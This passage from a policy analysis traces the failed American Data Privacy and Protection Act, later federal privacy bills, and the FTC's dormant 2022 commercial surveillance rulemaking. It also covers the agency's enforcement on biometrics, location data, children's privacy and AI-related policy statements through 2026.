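Section 207 would have barred companies from using personal data in a way that "discriminates in or otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services" on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. That list would have answered Phillips's complaint that the FTC Act names no protected groups. The section would probably also have covered disparate impact, because "otherwise makes unavailable" closely follows a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court relied on in its 2015 housing decision.

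The section would also have required large companies to assess each year any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". A company counted as large if it had annual revenue of at least $250 million and data on more than five million people, including sensitive data on more than 200,000. It would have had to describe the algorithm's purpose, data and outputs, and what it was doing to reduce harms such as disparate impact in housing, jobs, healthcare and credit. Companies of any size that knowingly developed algorithms for important decisions would have had to evaluate the design before using them. Both groups would have had to send their assessments or evaluations to the FTC, but could have chosen whether to publish a summary.

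However, the bill had a large gap in the area Bedoya used as his main example. Its definition of personal data excluded information that an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring. Section 207 would therefore not have covered a tool that ranked applicants' résumés and marked down women, though it would have covered a website that showed adverts for well-paid jobs mostly to men, because the site's data about its users does not come from job applications. Bedoya could have voted for a rule on résumé-ranking software without breaking his promise, at least on the narrow reading of "overlaps". He might also have argued for protecting groups that the bill left out, such as older people, but a critic could fairly have replied that Congress had just chosen its list of protected groups.

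The bill would have banned targeted advertising to anyone a company knew was under 17. The largest social media companies would also have been liable if they should have known. Companies would have needed consent from the teenager or a parent before passing the teenager's data to others. These provisions would have spared the FTC a dispute over whether the 1980 law still stops it from restricting children's advertising. But the bill did not restrict features such as autoplay and endless feeds, which Bedoya had asked about. At most, a large company might have had to consider harm to minors when it assessed the algorithm behind a feed.

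Companies would have had to provide privacy policies and consent requests in whichever of the country's ten most used languages they did business in. This would have helped people understand what they were agreeing to but done little about scams in languages other than English.

The bill classed biometric data, including fingerprints, voice prints, iris scans, face maps and gait, as sensitive. Companies could have collected it only where "strictly necessary" for a service the person had requested or for most of the purposes the bill listed. With some exceptions, they would have needed express consent to pass it on.

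This was stronger than anything in Section 5, but it only partly addressed Bedoya's concern about identifying people at a distance, because the permitted purposes included preventing crime and responding to trespass. A shop that scanned every customer's face to look for known thieves could have argued that the law allowed it, though it would have had to show that the scanning was strictly necessary. An FTC rule against such scanning would have been the hardest test of Bedoya's promise, because it would have forbidden something Congress had arguably permitted.

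### Why the bill failed

The ADPPA never reached the House floor. *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, lists the bill's last action as 30 December 2022, when the committee filed its report. The bill expired when that Congress ended four days later.

The main dispute was over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The bill would have overridden state laws on the matters it covered, with 19 categories of exceptions. States could have kept their civil rights and facial recognition laws, and Illinois could have kept its strict biometric privacy law. Californians would have kept their right to sue over data breaches, and the state's privacy agency could have enforced the federal act.

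This did not satisfy California. Two California Democrats cast the only votes against the bill in committee. The state's privacy agency opposed it in late July, arguing that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed. On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. As Speaker, she had great influence over which bills came to a vote.

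California's objection was reasonable from the state's point of view, because its legislature would have lost the power to strengthen its general privacy law as technology changed. But only five states had such a law at the time, and the ADPPA would have been a large improvement for people in the other 45.

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the House bill's enforcement provisions. In June she said that people should be able to sue from the first day rather than after four years, as the draft then provided. The House committee cut the wait to two years but kept other restrictions. People would have had to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general before suing, and could not have sued at all over a breach of the general data minimisation rule. Companies could still have required most adults to take disputes to private arbitration. Cantwell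 had her own privacy bill and did not take up the House's.

These objections are poor evidence for Wilson's fear. None of them depended on what the FTC was doing, and most came before the notice. The law firm WilmerHale (2022) had reported in June that preemption and private lawsuits might remain sticking points, and the same two issues had blocked earlier privacy bills. Pelosi spoke three weeks after the FTC's vote, but she repeated a complaint that California officials were already making before the vote.

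The fear had some basis, though. An FTC rule would have suited the bill's Californian critics better than the bill did, because it would normally have left stricter state laws in place. Knowing that the FTC was working on a rule may have made it easier for them to let the bill fail, and they would have had no reason to say so in public. But they already had enough reason to oppose the bill, so the notice probably made little difference to the outcome.

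### Privacy bills since 2022

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers published a draft of a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It kept a ban on discriminatory uses of data and would have let people opt out of important decisions made by algorithms. It would also have terminated the FTC's commercial surveillance rulemaking, directly addressing the question Bedoya had tried to settle with a promise.

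In June 2024 the House committee's leaders removed the civil rights and algorithm provisions from the privacy bill to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress. This showed a weakness in relying on Congress for Bedoya's first priority, protection against algorithmic discrimination, because legislators had treated it as a part of the bill they could give up in negotiations.

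House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act, or SECURE Data Act. A subcommittee of the same House committee held a hearing on the bill on 3 June, where members raised questions about consent, as reported in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Supporters said that 22 states now had privacy laws and that companies struggled to follow them all, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that supporters presented the bill as a sensible extension of those state laws, while opponents called it weak and too favourable to companies.

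The growth from five state laws to 22 has made the problem harder, because businesses have a better case for a single standard but many more states now have a law to defend. Even states that want to legislate later have reason to object. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would cap privacy protection and limit the state legislature's response to new technology. The FTC had never proposed a privacy rule under the 2022 notice, so opponents could not use one as an excuse, and they were still fighting over state law.

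The June hearing did not end the dispute. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the compliance company Captain Compliance, counted 49 federal privacy bills in September 2026.

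## What became of the rulemaking and of Bedoya's priorities

The FTC never proposed a privacy rule under the 2022 notice. Its staff worked towards one for about two years, but the proceeding has been dormant since Republicans took control of the agency. Progress on Bedoya's priorities therefore came mostly from cases against individual companies.

### From the public forum to the change of chair

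The FTC held a public forum on the notice on 8 September 2022, with panel discussions and time for the public to speak. It extended the deadline for written comments from 21 October to 21 November (*Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2024)*). It received more than 11,000 comments.

Both dissenters soon left, Phillips in October 2022 and Wilson in March 2023. For the next year Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya were the only commissioners. Ferguson and Holyoak took the Republican seats in the spring of 2024. The Democrats kept their majority until January 2025, so for more than two years they had the votes to propose a rule.

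In April 2024 the FTC seemed close to proposing a rule. According to The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say*, two people familiar with the plans said the proposed rule would emphasise data security and data minimisation. It would also address companies' responsibility for decisions made by algorithms and the effect of algorithmic errors on civil rights. This outline was much narrower than the notice's 95 questions and did not include a ban on targeted advertising. Samuel Levine, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, had said the week before that recent cases laid the groundwork for "market-wide rules".

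In May, observers still expected a proposed rule soon, according to *Return of the National Nanny or Restoration of the Cop*, from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group. But two years after the comment deadline, the FTC wrote in its priorities for late 2024 only that "[s]taff is reviewing the public comments".

### Whether the proceeding is still open

The FTC regularly publishes an agenda of the rules it is working on. In 2023 the agenda described the privacy rule as "newly proposed", which was misleading because the FTC had not published any text for it. The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), prepared after Ferguson became chair, more accurately called the rule "potential". It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 22 September 2025.

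The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, does not list the privacy rule. This doesn't prove that the agency has withdrawn the notice, because the agenda covers only rulemakings likely to affect small businesses and other small entities, and the FTC also dropped its reviews of the franchise and funeral rules from it. The agenda includes the vote and the official notice of removal for the FTC's abandoned ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts, but nothing similar for the privacy rule. However, it still lists another unfinished rule from Khan's time, about exaggerated earnings claims, so staff have probably stopped working on the privacy rule.

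The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* mentions the privacy rule only in a footnote. The White House budget office had asked the public which federal regulations to rescind, and seventeen replies concerned FTC rules or guides. At least one named the "Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rule", although no such rule existed. The FTC wrote that it had responded to the budget office but did not describe its response.

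"Dormant" is therefore the safest description of the rulemaking. A future majority could try to resume the work of Khan's FTC, since Section 18 sets no deadline for moving from an advance notice to a proposed rule. It would need to gather new evidence first, because the comment period closed nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the comments could not address how people have used chatbots since.

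Ferguson did close a different inquiry, into surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set different prices for different customers. The FTC had asked for public comments on the practice on 17 January 2025, in Khan's last days as chair. Ferguson ended that request less than a week later, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). Bedoya objected that one of the new chair's first acts was "to quietly remove the opportunity for the public to comment", as MediaPost reported. The closure had no legal effect on the 2022 notice.

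### Why no proposed rule appeared

The slow Section 18 procedure can't fully explain why the privacy rulemaking produced no rule, because the FTC completed a rule on hidden fees under the same statute and with the same commissioners. It published the advance notice on hidden fees on 8 November 2022, eleven weeks after the Federal Register printed the privacy notice. It proposed a rule a year later, held the hearing in April 2024 and adopted a final rule that December, after narrowing it to event tickets and short-term lodging.

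The fees rule dealt with a simple practice, advertising a price that leaves out mandatory charges. A data minimisation rule would have applied to most companies that hold consumer information, and the FTC would have had to estimate its costs and benefits before proposing it. This supports Phillips's practical objection to the notice. The agency had asked about so much that, after the comments came in, it still had to choose its subjects and find evidence on each.

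The FTC was also working on other rules, which took up staff time and commissioners' attention. In 2024 it finished rules on impersonation scams, fake reviews, car dealers, non-compete clauses and subscriptions, and strengthened its rule on health data breaches. Khan's majority apparently gave these rules priority over the privacy rule but never publicly explained why.

Court decisions gave the FTC more reason for caution. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Two months later, a federal court in Texas blocked the FTC's non-compete rule nationwide. That rule relied on a different power from Section 18, so the decision was not a direct precedent against a privacy rule. But both rulings made it riskier to base a rule on a disputed reading of "unfair", especially one that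 covers discrimination. They may have delayed the proposal, though that is an inference. The better-known defeats of the FTC's rules on car dealers and subscriptions came too late to have contributed to the delay.

The change of chair is the clearest cause of what happened after January 2025. In its 2026 priorities the FTC criticised "overactive rulemaking by the previous administration" and wrote that Congress had created the agency to be a "cop on the beat" rather than a maker of rules. That description is strange because Congress gave the FTC an explicit rulemaking power in 1975, and the same document acknowledges the power a few sentences later. In February 2025 President Trump also ordered independent agencies to send significant proposed and final rules to the White House budget office for review. While that order remained in force, anyone who revived the privacy rule would need to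 get it past both the White House and the Commission.

On 18 March 2025, Trump removed Bedoya and Slaughter, the two remaining commissioners who had voted for the notice. Both sued, but Bedoya resigned that June to take another job, and Slaughter continued the case. In September the Supreme Court allowed the president to keep her out of office while it considered whether he could dismiss commissioners without cause. The removals did not cause the privacy rule to fail, because Ferguson already controlled the agenda and Republicans were about to gain a majority anyway. By the summer of 2026 the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

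### Biometrics and location data

The Rite Aid case was the FTC's most important action on biometrics, one of Bedoya's priorities. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, partly because the company used poor photographs and did not test the system's accuracy. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. False matches were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid generally did not tell customers it was scanning them.

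The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated biometric system, it would have to test for errors and bias, tell customers about the system, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. Bedoya called this a strong baseline for an algorithmic fairness programme. But he said nobody should take the order as support for biometric surveillance in shops, and he urged legislators to pass stronger protections.

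The order imposed on one company roughly what a general rule might have imposed on all of them. It also showed that the FTC could address unequal error rates without relying on the disputed claim that discrimination is itself unfair. A false accusation of theft injures a customer of any race, and the higher error rate in some neighbourhoods was a risk the company should have checked. This theory is narrower than Bedoya's because it does not cover an accurate system with unequal results, but it is much easier to defend in court.

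The order did not bind other retailers, and the FTC generally still could not fine them for a first offence. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025. In May 2023 the FTC had published a broader policy statement on biometric information, which told every company how it interpreted Section 5. In its 2026 priorities the FTC wrote that it was rescinding that statement because it discouraged innovation and took an approach that "exceeds existing law".

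The FTC did more on location data, which Bedoya had added to his list in September 2022. It sued the data broker Kochava within weeks of the notice. In January 2024 it settled with another broker, X-Mode. The settlement was the first to ban a company from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics and places of worship. Similar orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla followed that December. These cases dealt with almost exactly the harm Bedoya had described in his speech.

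Republicans supported part of this work. Ferguson agreed in December 2024 that selling people's precise location without proper consent could be unfair, but he rejected charges based on sorting people into sensitive categories or keeping their data indefinitely. Under him the FTC also completed an order that bars General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. Location privacy has therefore lasted better than the rest of Bedoya's agenda since the change of chair.

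By April 2024 the FTC had 16 orders with data minimisation requirements, according to Levine's count in The Record. These individual orders still left large gaps. Brokers outside them could infer what the FTC objected to, but were not legally bound by their terms. A rule would have covered the whole market and allowed penalties for a first offence.

### Children, teenagers and fraud in other languages

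In January 2025 all five commissioners voted to update the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The update applies to children's data some of the limits that a general rule might have set for everyone. Companies must now get separate consent from parents before giving a child's data to others, unless the service requires the disclosure. They may not keep the data indefinitely, and they need a written security programme. The rule now also covers biometric identifiers.

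But COPPA covers only children under 13, and Bedoya had asked mainly about the mental health of teenagers. The FTC had also considered restricting the use of children's data to send notifications that encourage them to stay online, but it left that out of the final rule, which did not cover autoplay or endless feeds either. The FTC came closer to Bedoya's concern in July 2024, when it settled with the anonymous messaging app NGL. It had alleged that NGL unfairly marketed the app to children and teenagers despite the risk of bullying, and the order barred the company from offering it to anyone under 18. The settlement addressed one unusually risky app but did not establish when an ordinary social media feed is unlawful.

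The history of the children's rule also weakens the idea that Section 18 was the main obstacle to privacy rules. COPPA lets the FTC use the simpler procedure that most agencies follow, but the agency still took five and a half years from its first request for comments, in July 2019, to the final vote.

To address fraud in other languages, the FTC translated important material into 12 languages and worked on letting people report fraud in their own language, according to its late 2024 priorities. More than 27 million people in the United States speak a language other than English or Spanish. The FTC also completed the impersonation rule, which lets it seek penalties from fraudsters who impersonate a business or government agency in any language.

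Bedoya had also wanted to know whether social media companies could remove scams in languages other than English. In March 2023 the FTC ordered eight social media and video services to explain how they screen for fraudulent advertising, but it never required them to screen equally well in every language. A warning in Vietnamese helps people prepare for a scam but doesn't stop a platform from carrying the advert.

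### Discrimination and AI policy in 2026

Bedoya's first priority, discrimination, has fared worst. In August 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to approve a policy statement that ended the enforcement theory his vote had helped establish. The agency also criticised a common way of measuring discrimination, in which investigators estimate borrowers' race from surnames and addresses because lenders often don't record it. The FTC objected that investigators are then guessing who belongs to which group as well as inferring that the company discriminated.

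That objection deserves more weight than the statement's other criticisms of statistics, because errors in the estimates can create or hide a disparity. It justifies testing the method and reporting its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that disparities are imaginary. Investigators who aren't allowed to estimate race will often be unable to check for disparities.

The FTC is still pursuing some rulemaking, and in March 2026 it opened new proceedings on rental housing fees and subscriptions. The law firm Steptoe (2026) reported that the agency cited more than 100,000 complaints about subscription practices over five years and asked for economic data and studies to build a record that would survive a legal challenge. The subscription notice is the kind of focused notice that Phillips had wanted in 2022. In it, the FTC cited the Eighth Circuit's decision against its earlier subscription rule,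 which gave the agency reason to be careful.

In January 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in rulemaking. His bureau would instead focus on children's privacy, including conflicts between COPPA and age checks (Coyer, 2026, *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*). The agency had already brought several COPPA cases in 2025, including one that Disney settled for $10 million.

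Without a rule, the FTC has turned to policy statements, which explain how it reads the law but do not create new duties. On 1 July 2026 it proposed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until the end of the month. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as an example and argued that federal law displaces such laws where they conflict with it.

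The FTC argues that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company may deceive them if it deliberately steers a system towards some other goal without telling them. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm blog, explained that this could include changing outputs to avoid liability for discrimination under state law. Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a fact, generally would not count as deception. A company could reduce its risk by disclosing the change prominently, but not by burying it in the terms of service.

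The effect on bias correction depends on what the correction does. If a vendor finds that its résumé tool scores women below equally qualified men and fixes the error, the tool becomes more accurate, so the vendor has not suppressed accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center made a similar point in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, arguing that the FTC was wrong to treat work on bias as making systems less accurate. The case is harder if the vendor lowers the weight of a factor that does predict performance, such as gaps in employment, to get more equal results. That may make the tool less accurate, and an employer could reasonably want to know about it.

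Disclosure would solve much of this problem for hiring software, since many employers would welcome a tool that reduced their own legal risk. The proposal is still likely to discourage useful work. A vendor often can't tell in advance whether regulators will see a change as fixing an error or as pursuing an ideological goal, and it may decide that leaving the tool alone is safer. The advocacy group Free Press warned in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the threat extends to models that correct for bias. Bedoya had wanted companies to look for discriminatory results, but the proposal would not require them to, and they would take on some legal risk if they acted on what they found.

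The FTC returned to personalised prices in August 2026, again without a rule. It proposed a policy under which companies could face federal charges for secretly varying prices according to what they think each customer will pay (ABC News, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, 2026). The policy covers part of the subject on which Ferguson had closed comments nineteen months earlier. But it targets secrecy, so it would do little for a customer who knows that a shop is using her data to charge her more.

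The agency is also using its existing power to investigate. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor for harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and what they do with the personal information people share in conversations. Companies must answer such orders, so the agency can learn facts that a public request for comments would miss. But the orders don't limit what the companies do, and a first violation of Section 5 still generally carries no fine.
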